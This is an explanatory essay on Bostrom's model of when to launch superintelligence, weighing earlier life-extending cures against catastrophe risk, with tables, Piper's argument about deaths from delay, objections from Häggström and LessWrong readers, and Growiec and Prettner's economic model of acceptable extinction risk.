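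| Cures arrive | Catastrophe would come | 1,400-year lives | 1,400-year lives, discounted | 60-year lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (no launch) | Never | 40 | 18.2 | 40 |
| After 5 years | At launch | 992 | 23.3 | 46.1 |
| After 40 years | At launch | 432 | 15.8 | 37.9 |
| After 5 years | After 40 years | 999 | 27.4 | 51.7 |
| After 40 years | After 40 years | 437 | 19.1 | 42.9 |

With 1,400-year lives and no discounting, launching comes out so far ahead that choosing dates selectively can't change the decision. In the other two columns, launching comes out behind only with late cures and an early catastrophe, which is Colin's combination.

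With discounting, launching stops being worthwhile once the cures take more than about 21 years. Amodei's range of five to ten years is well under that. Colin puts the cures 30 years after the catastrophe, so he would decide against launching. But on the earlier estimates he could explain a lag of at most 18 years, which would make launching worthwhile, so his decision depends on the years he can't explain.

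Ruth expects early cures and a late danger. At a 20% risk, her late date for the danger doesn't change the decision, because launching is already the better choice when the cures take five years and the catastrophe comes at launch. At a 50% risk, the date does change the decision. With discounting, launching is worth 14.6 years if the catastrophe would come at launch and 24.9 if it would come 40 years later, compared with 18.2 for never launching. A late catastrophe counts for little in the model because most people alive today would be dead by then anyway, and the model leaves out anyone born later.

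The date of the cures also affects how long to wait. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year. With discounting, the best wait is about four years if the cures come five years after launch, and almost 19 years if they come 40 years after. Without discounting, the same change lengthens the wait only from about eight months to 13 months.

Early cures are a reason to hurry superintelligence only if they depend on it. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that medicine will slow age-related decline by 90% within five years without AGI. It might then make sense to wait 50 years before launching AGI, because most people could expect to live that long and AI would be much safer by then. Ruth, too, has less reason to want superintelligence soon if she expects narrow AI to deliver her cures.

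### The lives lost to delay

The journalist Kelsey Piper had already described the harm of delay in 2023, in reply to someone who accused supporters of a moratorium on AI of forgetting the terminally ill. Piper wrote that about 150,000 people die every day, and that sufficiently advanced medicine could in some sense prevent nearly all of those deaths. AI able to do a scientist's work could increase the number of top biomedical researchers from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions. Someone who had expected a cure for cancer by 2200 should then expect a good chance of one within years of such AI arriving.

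At 150,000 deaths a day, delaying the cures by a year would lead to up to 55 million more deaths. A delay to AI delays the cures equally whether they come five or 40 years after AI, but the lag affects whose lives are at stake. If the lag is five years, many of these people are old or ill today, whereas if it is 40 years, most are young or middle-aged today and have more time to wait for safer AI.

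Piper accepted an early date for the cures but still wanted AI development to go much more slowly. Piper's grandparents were in their nineties, and faster AI might have been their best chance of living more than a few more years, but the risk of a catastrophe with no recovery seemed too high to Piper.

### Objections from Häggström and forum readers

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accepts that people should weigh AI's benefits against its risks, but finds the model's conclusions reckless. He objects most to the model's narrow focus on people alive today. He argues that presenting the results as what follows from one moral view lets Bostrom disown them when challenged, while the paper still encourages people to rush.

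Häggström also thinks the model ignores what people want. He guesses that most people would be appalled by an offer to live to 1,000 in exchange for even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He doesn't base this on a survey, but Bostrom doesn't test his assumptions on the public either. Häggström wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent.

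Readers on LessWrong raised similar objections, and Bostrom replied to several of them in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that he wouldn't defend the focus on existing people as the correct view, but that it could be part of a more plausible view, so its implications were worth working out. When a reader objected that people want their children to have happy lives, he answered that they also care about their parents, who would gain from an earlier launch. His answer doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue after everyone now alive has died.

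Bostrom compared the analysis to advice for a patient, who still decides whether to have surgery. The comparison is weaker for superintelligence, because nobody can opt out of a launch the way a patient can refuse an operation. Bostrom also conceded that people might well quote the paper misleadingly, as one reader had predicted.

Another reader argued that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble humanity's survival on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments mostly serve the living and spend much more on them than on problems such as nuclear waste. The reader answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

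This difference has a large effect on the model's results. One commenter proposed letting people give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the basic model, with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, that lengthens the wait from eight months to almost 11 years and lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%.

Another objection is based on a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can also stand for the share of people a launch is expected to kill. Under the model, it would then be acceptable to kill 96% of people for certain so that the other 4% could live for 1,400 years, because 0.04 × 1,400 = 56, which is more than 40. Most people would find that monstrous. A defender could reply that a risk shared by everyone is fairer than certain death for most people, but the model has no term for fairness.

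Commenters also complained that the paper treats life extension without superintelligence as a side case and doesn't estimate how likely it is. Bostrom agreed that progress in life extension would be a reason to wait longer, but said it had been slow so far. He hoped AI might speed it up before superintelligence arrives, and saw this as another reason to pause late.

### An economic model that accepts far less risk

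Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study a similar gamble with wealth as the prize instead of longer life. In their model, a planner acts for all of humanity and discounts the future. AI could raise economic growth from 1.75% a year to 30%, but only by taking over most important decisions, and it might then cause human extinction.

The answer depends mainly on θ (theta), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The table uses a discount rate of 3%. Its last column gives the shortest time after the takeover that the planner would accept if extinction were certain.

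| θ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Shortest acceptable time to certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% | 20 years |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

Growiec and Prettner prefer values of θ above 1, which most of the studies they cite support. At these values, the benefit of consumption has a ceiling. When θ is 1.5, the benefit of consuming *C* times the subsistence level is 2 × (1 − 1/√*C*), which never reaches 2. Their results imply that people today already consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which puts them at 99.5% of the ceiling. AI can therefore add at most about 0.5%, which is too little for the planner to risk everything.

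The figure of 47,000 times subsistence seems far too high. At 50 times subsistence, the same formula gives an acceptable risk of about 9%, which is much more than 0.28% but still far below Bostrom's 97%.

Bostrom's model has no such ceiling. Even when he assumes that each extra year adds less value, a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much before discounting. He also cites a 2024 paper by the economist Charles Jones, who found that the acceptable risk is much higher if AI reduces deaths as well as raising incomes. Someone who mainly expects AI to make people richer should therefore accept much less risk than someone who expects it to end ageing, even if they agree on every date.
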